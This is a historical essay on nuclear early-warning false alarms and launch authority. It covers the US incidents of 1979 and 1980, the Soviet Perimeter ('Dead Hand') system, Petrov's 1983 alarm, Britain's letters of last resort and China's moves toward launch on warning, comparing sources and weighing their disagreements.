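In November 1979 officials took almost six minutes to reject a false alarm. If they had needed as long to confirm a real attack, about 14 of 20 minutes would have remained, and aides would have needed some of that time to find the president and explain the choices. Robert Gates, who served on Jimmy Carter's National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, expected the president to have three to seven minutes to decide.

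A submarine attack could leave no time to decide. In 1981 Pentagon analysts considered an attack in which Soviet submarines fired at the American command system while American forces were on high alert. They found that 3.5 minutes would pass between the first missile breaking the surface and the first strikes on command posts and communications. In that time officers had to assess the warning, the president had to decide, and the order had to go out. If sending the order took the four minutes that McDonnell Douglas had allowed, that step alone would have taken half a minute longer than the time available. The analysts concluded that no combination of systems and procedures was fast enough.

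### What the president had to decide

The president had to decide what to strike as well as whether to launch. Wainstein and colleagues describe a handbook of choices that the Joint Chiefs had prepared. The president could strike only nuclear forces, add other military targets, or add cities and industry as well. He could also spare China, or the centres of government around Moscow and Peking. Exercises in the 1960s showed that leaders would have had to choose knowing little more than that warheads were coming, roughly where and when they would land, and perhaps which country had sent them.

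The panel that reviewed the Defense Department in 1970 compared this with official policy. The United States was supposed to retaliate only after an "unmistakable attack", and to fit its response to the attack's source, size and type. The panel doubted that any president could be sure of an attack, as the first requirement demanded. Wainstein and colleagues report a similar judgment about the second. Officials had designed the system mainly to alert the forces, and they did not expect it to give leaders a reliable picture of an attack's early stages.

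This limitation dates from the 1960s, when missile warning systems existed to get bombers off the ground. A false alarm did little harm because bombers could turn back, but a missed attack would have been disastrous, so it made sense to set the sensors to report anything suspicious. Launch on warning used the same reports to justify firing missiles, a decision that required much stronger evidence.

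### The moon, 5 October 1960

The first radar of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System began operating at Thule, in Greenland, on 30 September 1960. Five days later it reported a possible missile threat after picking up its own signals bouncing back from the moon.

The system predicted no points of impact, as it should have for missiles heading to North America. Both the Strategic Air Command and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that collects warning data, treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filters so that the moon could not cause another false alarm. Even if officers had believed the report, the main result would probably have been a mass take-off of bombers, since the United States then had very few long-range missiles.

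In 1978 Carter visited the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, and asked about false alarms. Brzezinski (1978) replied in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven since 1960, most recently in December 1976. Each time, the NORAD commander had to state whether he was confident that the attack was real, and each time he answered "no".

### How officers checked a warning

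By the end of the 1970s, officers could compare two kinds of evidence. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket's exhaust within minutes of launch, and radars later tracked the missile itself. Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, investigated the alarms of June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), calls checking satellite and radar evidence against each other a critical feature of the system's design.

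NORAD analysed the data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and sent the results to the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and a reserve command post in Maryland. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radar also reported directly to all four posts, so officers could compare the raw reports with NORAD's version. The Greenland radar and most others reported only to NORAD. So for an attack by land-based missiles, the other three posts received the second kind of evidence, from radar, only through NORAD's computers.

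Duty officers held a missile display conference to discuss anything ambiguous. If the NORAD commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and started steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America. Four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

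The first of the four came on 3 October 1979, two days after the new war plan, which included a launch-under-attack option, took effect. A rocket body falling out of orbit triggered a false warning of a submarine-launched missile at a radar in Mount Hebo, Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes the same alarm. In that account, the Pentagon told William Odom that a submarine had fired a missile off the Oregon coast. Odom, who opposed the new option, wrote that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

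Another alarm began on 15 March 1980, when Soviet submarines near the Kuril Islands fired four real missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### The test data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a mass attack. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, later told Carter that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while a National Security Archive summary of records released later puts the number of ballistic missiles on the screens at 1,400. The computers automatically sent the same picture to command centres elsewhere in the United States and in Canada and Britain. The picture came from data that engineers had written to test the system with a realistic Soviet attack. Wright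 (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that it had the marks of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, so nothing in the pattern showed that it was false.

*NORAD False Alarm*, a set of memoranda by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), includes Brown's account of how sensor data exposed the error. In less than a minute, officials at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the reports reaching them directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working normally, and had detected no launches and no submarine-launched missiles. A threat assessment conference declared the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm.

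By then preparations had begun. Ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the alarm about something Carter's staff could easily check, so his version is probably right on this point.

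His figure of six minutes is less certain. According to the Archive's summary of the later records, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared on its screens that an "attack was underway". But NORAD officers told Hart that December that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. The command posts may have reached different conclusions at different times, since Brown credits the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon with noticing the discrepancies first. If NORAD did believe in the attack after eight minutes, the officers mainly responsible for judging it were still wrong when more than a quarter of the flight time had passed.

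In the 1979 false alarm, software that was testing NORAD's computers somehow passed its simulated attack to the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the false alarm, the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million.

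### The failed circuit of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon afterwards the screen showed incoming land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screen, previously clear, began to show submarine-launched ones. The duty officer there called a display conference and then a higher-level threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as his way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the threat assessment conference set off further precautions.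 The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave and took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that there was no threat.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different things.

NORAD tried to find the fault by running its equipment in the same configuration, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false warning recurred. Odom's White House memorandum of that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), notes that some bomber crews started their engines again, though officers resolved the alarm without a threat assessment conference.

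Investigators blamed an integrated circuit worth 46 cents. To check its lines, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. No program compared the outgoing message with the analysis behind it, and nobody at NORAD could see what the other posts were receiving. In its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, therefore attributes the failures to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks. Any circuit will eventually fail, but this failure caused a nuclear alarm because the test message had the same format as a real warning.

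NORAD changed the format, added the missing checks and gave its officers a display of outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's report, under most conditions, with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft. The diagnosis was still uncertain. Brown reported to Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

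### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story from these months is in Gates's memoir. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and make sure the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and he did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

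The Archive placed this in November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes supports that date. Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better, because the June alarm began shortly before half past two. The total of 2,200 also seems to fit the June alarm, in which a circuit wrote twos among zeros. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him and may have merged the two alarms.

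Whichever date is correct, the story shows what Brzezinski knew during the alarm, which the official inquiries leave out. They describe the command posts, where by their accounts officers doubted the attack almost at once. Brzezinski had only a telephone, and the doubts took two more calls to reach him. By then he had decided what to advise.

### What one alarm is worth

How much to trust an alarm depends partly on how often false alarms occur and how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the base rate. The following illustration assumes one false alarm a year, the rate Lawrence Lynn expected from the new satellite in 1969. The other numbers are invented.

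Suppose the satellite never misses a real attack and the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years, the satellite would give about 1,000 false alarms and one true alarm, so any single alarm would have roughly a 0.1% chance of being real.

Suppose a radar also checks each alarm and wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, it would confirm one false alarm and one real attack over the same period, so half of confirmed alarms would be real. But if both reports pass through the same faulty computer, and the radar wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 10 as a result, it would confirm 100 false alarms for every real attack. Only about 1% of confirmed alarms would then be real.

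An attack is more likely in a severe crisis, so the right-hand column of the table uses a higher chance, 1 in 10, over a period in which the satellite would still give one false alarm.

| Evidence | Chance the attack is real, quiet year (1 in 1,000) | Chance the attack is real, crisis (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 0.1% | 9% |
| Satellite and an independent radar | 50% | 99% |
| Satellite and a radar that shares a fault | 1% | 50% |

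In a quiet year, the low base rate of attacks protects against mistakes, because an officer can reasonably think a broken machine is more likely than a surprise attack. A crisis removes much of that protection. It would then be dangerous for a president to believe wrongly that the two sensors are independent. He would be 99% sure of an attack that had only an even chance of being real, and 99% might well seem enough to act on.

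The illustration is crude. A real crisis might last only weeks, which would leave less time for false alarms and make each one more credible. But forces on alert move about and test their equipment, which creates more chances for false alarms. The rate of one a year is also uncertain. Brzezinski's count gives 0.4 a year, which would raise the figure for a lone alarm in a quiet year to about 0.25%, while the four threat assessment conferences took place within eight months, which implies a higher rate.

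The McDonnell Douglas analysts took it for granted that different warning systems would fail independently, and called the chance of two giving matching false alarms at the same time "infinitesimal". That may have been true of the sensors, since the moon does not give off the heat of a rocket. But in November 1979 the false data entered after the sensors, in the computers that combined their reports, and in June 1980 they entered later still, in the link to the other command posts. Several headquarters saw missiles on their screens because they all received messages from the same source. The randomness of the June fault helped to expose it. If the circuit had sent the same plausible number to every post, officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt and would have had to rely on the direct sensor reports alone.

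### Whether the safeguards worked

Brown thought the November alarm had vindicated the system. He told Carter that people at every level had acted responsibly and that the design put "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about what happened in June. They wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war. They considered starting the bombers' engines prudent, because the crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and could not strike anything without further orders.

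The record supports much of this. Officers examined 147 possible threats in 18 months and never called the president into a conference. They had constant practice at recognising false signals and could check them against direct sensor reports. Even after a bomber had started its engines, many more steps were needed before a nuclear attack.

GAO was less comfortable, and its 1981 report found that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither statement contradicts Hart and Goldwater, who were considering only the risk of nuclear war. Brown himself became more worried after the alarms of May and June 1980, which included a minor one on 28 May. He told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false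 alert. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the 1985 testimony, confirms that false events had continued after the repairs.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence when there are few serious cases. Brzezinski's seven alarms and the four threat assessment conferences make 11. If officers had a 24% chance of badly mishandling each one, they would still have avoided doing so in all 11 about one time in 20. Counting all 147 display conferences lowers the chance of mishandling each case that would give the same odds to 2%, but most of those cases looked nothing like a mass attack, so they are weaker evidence of how officers would handle one.

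Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose argument the Archive summarises, thinks the circumstances were favourable. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if the two governments had been in an acute confrontation, officials might have been more nervous and launched bombers or done worse. He also argues that by blaming a tape or a circuit, the Pentagon avoided asking what was wrong with the design of the command system. GAO's findings about the unchecked messages support this criticism, although the 1980 repairs corrected that weakness.

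Time is the harder problem for Brown's case. If his figure of six minutes is right, officials rejected the November alarm with time to spare for an attack from Soviet territory. But the display showed more than 200 submarine missiles, and in the submarine attack that the Pentagon studied in 1981, the command system had 3.5 minutes. To launch before losing it, the president would have had to act about two and a half minutes before the conference reached its conclusion. Even equally competent officers would by then have only begun to notice reasons for doubt, without time to resolve them.

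Hart and Goldwater also noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and they asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray signals. Every extra check against a false alarm leaves less time to respond to a real attack. The Strategic Air Command's new rule about comparing reports made it less likely that a faulty circuit would send crews running to their bombers, but slightly more likely that a real attack would catch the bombers on the ground. That trade-off is tolerable for bombers because their first step can be reversed. A government with missiles in silos must either risk losing them while officers finish checking or fire them before the checks are complete.

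The senators recommended one safeguard that did not depend on better machines, which was keeping the officers who judged whether the country was under attack separate from those responsible for responding. A commander whose own missiles are about to be destroyed has a strong reason to believe the warning, and NORAD had no missiles to lose. But under launch on warning, the president would still have had to decide both whether the attack was real and how to respond within the same few minutes.

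American checks could not control how the Soviet Union interpreted American precautions. Brezhnev expressed "a feeling of extreme anxiety" about the November alarm in the *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*. Washington replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". In June 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see American bombers starting their engines and raise their own alert, which American sensors would then report as a further sign of attack. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." In 1983 Soviet officers had to deal with a false alarm of their own.

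## How the Soviet Union, Britain and China handled the same problem

Every nuclear power has to plan for an attack that might kill its leaders or leave them only minutes to decide. Soviet leaders kept tight control in peacetime, but they built a system that let officers in a bunker order retaliation if contact with Moscow was lost. British prime ministers leave sealed letters of instruction for submarine captains. China planned for decades to absorb an attack before replying, and is now acquiring the means to launch before an attack lands. Other nuclear powers therefore loosened control as the United States did, though nothing released so far shows these three governments giving field commanders as much standing authority as Eisenhower did.

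### Who could order a Soviet launch

The Soviet Union began with much stricter custody. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, recounts that for the first decade the weapons industry, not the armed forces, stored and assembled the bombs. A special military directorate took over in 1958 but still kept warheads apart from aircraft and the early land-based missiles. Soviet bombers apparently never patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. Crews gained custody of armed ICBMs only in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos.

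The command system that followed made a launch physically impossible in peacetime. Leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the links that could carry a launch order. The General Secretary of the Communist Party almost certainly could not send it alone. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, believes the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also had to take part. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

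A first strike needed a further step. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the system would not transmit a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the warning network. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to tell the central command post to generate that signal by hand, whereas an American president can order a first strike without anyone's agreement.

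In Moscow, the people who shared control over nuclear weapons were mostly soldiers. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, wrote in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a 1990s paper for an American commission on missile threats, that the General Staff held the codes and could start an attack with or without political permission. For three days during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch.

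In *Mad Fiction*, Blair (2014) writes that the Soviet Union avoided predelegation because it was "anathema" to a political culture of central control. That seems right for standing authority, although Podvig thinks planners in the 1960s assumed there would be time to delegate in a crisis if necessary. Centralisation also meant that if a surprise attack had destroyed Moscow, nobody outside the city could have retaliated.

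### How Perimeter worked

Soviet engineers built Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand, to solve this problem. It entered service in the mid-1980s, and Blair described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993 under the headline "Russia's Doomsday Machine". Accounts from Podvig, the 2001 chapter and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) fit together into five steps.

1. In a crisis, or after a first warning of attack, the leaders activate the system. The preliminary command also gives a reserve command post permission to launch if certain conditions are met.
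2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring ground shocks, radiation and air pressure.
3. The equipment checks whether the post can still reach the leadership and the General Staff. If it can, the decision stays with them.
4. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, authority to launch passes to the duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. If those officers give the order, command rockets take off and broadcast it, with the necessary codes, for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields.

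Missiles in silos could respond to the broadcast without their crews doing anything.

### How far it was automatic

General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told the American researcher John Hines about a system that would launch every surviving missile without anyone pushing a button, even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. He said it was switched off and meant only for a crisis. Another Soviet insider contradicted him. Hines interviewed both men for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

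Nine months later Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines that the Soviet Union never built it. According to Hines and colleagues, Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin himself.

The other evidence supports Surikov. The 2001 chapter describes an original plan under which Perimeter, once activated, would have fired its command rockets unless someone stopped it within a set time. Officials dropped the plan because they feared they might be unable to stop the system. Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s about a related idea of switching on an automatic mode in a period of danger and telling the United States. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, likewise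 describes a system whose sensors could not fire the rockets without a small crew of duty officers.

So a person would have had to order the launch, but the steps after that order could run without people. In that sense, Blair's 1990s description of Perimeter as "quasi-automatic" is fair. In an American silo field, the launch crews also have to act, so they have a chance to refuse. Perimeter removed that chance and left the decision to a few officers in one bunker. Nobody outside the Russian military knows how much freedom those officers' instructions gave them.

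Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the arrangement as a delegation of launch authority to a lower-level official, which makes it similar to predelegation. But the Soviet officers held that authority only after their leaders had activated the system and sensors had registered explosions, whereas the American Atlantic commander's instructions let him assume an attack from silence alone. Perimeter's two conditions were stricter, but one stray warhead on Moscow could have met both. The officers would then have had to work out from inside a bunker whether it was an accident.

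### Whether it bought time

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war by mistake less likely. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may launch because waiting could mean dying before retaliating. If Perimeter is on, the leader can wait, because someone else will retaliate if the warning is true, and nothing will happen if it is false and no explosions follow. Blair, who was far more worried about Russian forces than Podvig is, also listed Perimeter and deeper bunkers among things that could let Russia rely less on a quick launch.

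The reasoning holds for the command system, but Perimeter could only transmit an order and could not protect the missiles meant to receive it. The argument therefore works only for a government prepared to lose most of its land-based missiles. Blair and Podvig disagree mainly about whether Soviet leaders were prepared to do so.

Perimeter apparently still exists. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* relays a Russian news report in which General Viktor Yesin, who led the missile forces' main staff in the 1990s, discussed the system and its modernisation.

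### The dispute over Soviet launch on warning

According to the National Security Archive, Blair held that launch on warning became central to Soviet and later Russian strategy as warning systems improved. He described procedures in the 1990s that allowed less than 15 minutes between detecting an attack and launching, with the president deciding within ten. Officers drilled these procedures regularly. Podvig, however, argues that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. A government commission studied the question in the late 1960s and recommended riding out an attack before retaliating. From the early 1980s the military prepared to respond faster, but leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

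Some of the disagreement comes from a Russian term usually translated as "retaliatory-meeting strike". Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on strategic programmes since the 1960s, explained that it meant launching after the first enemy warheads had landed and while others were still on their way. Western writers often took it to mean launch on warning. The 2001 chapter also interpreted it that way and named launch on warning as a main option, but Khromov later persuaded Podvig that this was a mistake.

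Korobushin, however, used the same term in the Western sense, to mean launching before anything has exploded. He had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, and he told Hines that the main objective was to be able to launch "as soon as launches were detected". Satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radars would confirm them at about 14 minutes. The order needed 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so the leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide.

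Korobushin was talking about missiles fired from the United States. Western submarines in the North Atlantic were only about 2,000 miles from Moscow, and their missiles would have arrived much sooner. The Soviet Union also had no forward radars like the American one in Greenland to confirm an attack early. Podvig thinks this geography made launch on warning extremely risky, however good the satellites became.

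Soviet spending supports the same conclusion. In the 1980s the Soviet Union hardened its newest missiles so that they could take off while neighbouring silos were being hit. According to Khromov, this cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s. A government that expected to launch before the first impact would have had little need for it, except as insurance.

Surikov held a third view, insisting that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first because well-informed officials doubted that their forces could ride out an attack. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines's doctoral thesis (1995), concludes from the interviews as a whole that the military would have preferred to strike first but was deeply pessimistic about managing it, and so prepared extensively both to launch on tactical warning and to retaliate after an attack. That seems the safest reading. Podvig himself accepts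 that the system technically allowed launch on warning, so the Soviet Union, like the United States, had the capability, whether or not its leaders would have used it.

How tempting it would have been for Soviet leaders to launch on warning depends on how much retaliation they thought was enough. Podvig and Blair cite similar figures for Soviet retaliation but reach opposite conclusions. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive and to destroy 80 targets in the United States, and he concludes that there was no pressure to "use them or lose them". Blair reported that the General Staff feared having perhaps only tens of weapons left, and he concluded that the pressure was severe.

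Podvig and Blair also describe different periods. By the later 1990s Russia usually had two of its 26 missile submarines at sea and kept most of its mobile launchers in garages. Riding out an attack was a much worse option for that force than for the Soviet one, so Podvig may be right about the 1970s and Blair about the years after 1991.

### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites, reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported more, five in total according to Sweeney (2022) in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. The reports came at a tense time, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner.

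Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the operators watching the satellite's picture could not see any missiles. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He later explained that he had not expected an attack without warning, and that an American attack would have involved more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellites, which had formally entered service only nine months before, were unreliable. Investigators later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

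Petrov, who is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch anything. He could decide whether to tell his superiors to believe the alarm, but he could not have kept it to himself, because the computer had apparently already sent it to the General Staff. Three higher command posts would have assessed the alarm whatever he said. Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was ready to act on it, and he thinks the worst they could have done was ask the leaders for a preliminary command.

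That judgment relies on Podvig's view of Soviet strategy, which Blair disputed. But even Korobushin's account supports nearly the same conclusion, because he said that the military did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked it, and the radars would have had nothing to track. Petrov's report mattered less as the last barrier to war than as a reason for everyone above him to stay calm. Making it still took courage, since he had to contradict a system whose designers were proud of having left the assessment to computers.

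Soviet officers had already seen false alarms that looked more serious. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme to impress a visiting party official, without telling anyone. The warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff, and an army command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order.

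### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. It was larger than any rocket previously fired from the site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

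According to Blair, the rocket looked like a missile from a Western submarine and triggered the system's first countdown to a launch decision. The alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and he conferred with his advisers for about eight minutes, finishing a couple of minutes before the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* adds that Russian forces received a signal to raise their readiness.

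The next day Yeltsin announced that he had used the briefcase. Podvig doubts this because he has found no disinterested and well-informed source who confirms that anyone activated the terminals that day. Some evidence suggests that officials showed Yeltsin how the device worked a day later. For this Podvig cites a 2014 message from Blair, so Blair may have become less sure of the story himself. An outline attached to his paper from the 1990s had already labeled the incident "how serious?"

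If Yeltsin did open the briefcase, his options depend on whose account of the system is right. If Podvig is right, he could have agreed to a preliminary command and then waited for explosions that would not have come. If Blair is right, he could have ordered a launch against the West because of one rocket. In either case he would have had good reason to wait, because relations with the United States were friendly and a single missile made no sense as an attack.

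### What Russia says now

In October 2018 Vladimir Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual gathering of foreign-policy specialists, that Russia would use nuclear weapons only once it was certain that someone was attacking its territory. He used the term "retaliatory-meeting strike", though not in the sense Khromov did. He described a warning system that would detect the missiles and establish within seconds where they were heading, after which Russia would reply. Russians would go to heaven as martyrs, he said, while the attackers would "simply perish". The National Security Archive takes his remarks as a strong sign that Russia plans to strike back on warning.

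The 2020 version of Russia's written nuclear doctrine lists "reliable data" on the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. In November 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons. Neither passage requires the incoming weapons to be nuclear.

Podvig accepts that the wording allows a launch on sensor data alone and that Russia has the technical means to do it. He suspects the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, as Reagan's 1981 directive was. The geography has not changed. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, saw no reason to think that either country had given up any of its Cold War options, whether striking first, launching on warning or retaliating.

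### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain handles the problem with letters that each new prime minister writes by hand to the captains of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that neither the prime minister nor the prime minister's chosen deputy can give an order. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

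No prime minister's letter of last resort has been published. The prime minister is usually said to have four options: order the captain to retaliate, order the captain not to, put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States, or leave the decision to the captain. The captain must also be sure that Britain has been destroyed, and one of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The crew can fire without a code from London, because a code held there might be lost if the government were destroyed.

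Furtherance, the American instructions of the 1960s, dealt with the same emergency and had the same weakness, because in both arrangements a leader settles the response before the attack happens. A letter that orders retaliation is as rigid as the orders Johnson revised in 1968, and one that leaves the choice to the captain's judgment fully predelegates the decision to him.

The letters are much narrower than Furtherance, though. Until the 1968 revision, Furtherance also let commanders answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons while the president was alive but out of reach. A British letter applies only after the state has collapsed. Britain also keeps its weapons on submarines, which an enemy would struggle to find, so the captain doesn't have to fire quickly to avoid losing them. The captain would have to act without the prime minister, but could spend days listening to the radio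 and thinking first.

Because no enemy can know what the letter orders, a prime minister can decline to kill millions of people for no purpose without weakening deterrence. But the secrecy also means that nobody reviews the orders. Johnson's advisers could at least read Furtherance and ask for changes, whereas a careless letter would stay in its safe until the prime minister resigned or the captain needed it.

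### China moves towards launch on warning

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and a government white paper on arms control repeated the promise in November 2025. For most of that time, its forces were consistent with the pledge. China had few missiles, stored most of its warheads apart from them, and expected to retaliate some time after an attack, on orders from the Communist Party's top leaders.

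Chinese military writers have wanted a faster option for more than a decade. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Academy of Military Science, argued that China could launch once it had confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way. In 2015 an official white paper promised better strategic early warning and rapid reaction.

The Pentagon now thinks much of this capability exists. Its annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, describes progress towards what China calls an "early warning counterstrike". Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, and large ground radars can then check the alert. The Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. In December 2024 Chinese crews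 fired several ICBMs in quick succession, as a launch on warning would require.

The Pentagon has reasons to stress the threat, and China has not confirmed that it has such a policy. But the silos are visible in commercial satellite pictures, and fixed silos in Gansu create the same pressure as those in Montana. China's arsenal is also growing, from roughly 600 warheads to perhaps 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

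Chinese strategists can argue that launching on warning respects China's no-first-use pledge because the enemy would have fired first, but after a false alarm China would be the first to use nuclear weapons. To launch within minutes, China also has to keep warheads on its missiles. It used to store them separately, which made a hasty or unauthorised launch almost impossible.

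## How strict the rule was, and why leaders loosened or tightened it

China used to store its warheads away from its missiles. This kept the decision to use nuclear weapons with the top leaders, gave them time to make it, and made it physically harder for anyone else to launch an attack. Most nuclear powers have been strict on some of these points and lax on others, so it helps to compare them on each point separately.

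| Arrangement | Who could decide | Time to decide | What they would have known | What physically stopped anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1948 | The president | Weeks | The course of the war so far | Civilian custody of the bombs |
| American predelegation, about 1960 | The president, or a senior commander who could not reach him | Minutes in air defence, possibly longer elsewhere | Local reports, perhaps with Washington silent | Procedures, but no coded locks |
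| American launch on warning, 1979 | The president or a successor | About three to seven minutes | Satellite and radar data, before any explosion | Coded locks on bombers and silo missiles, none on submarines |
| Soviet Perimeter, mid-1980s | Duty officers in a bunker, once leaders had activated the system | No known deadline | Explosions on Soviet soil and silence from Moscow | Launch links that stayed disconnected until leaders acted |
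| British submarines | The prime minister by letter, or the captain if the letter leaves it to him | Days | That the British state had apparently collapsed | Crew procedures, but no outside code |
| China before its new silos | The party's top leaders | Hours or days | That nuclear weapons had landed | Warheads stored apart from missiles |

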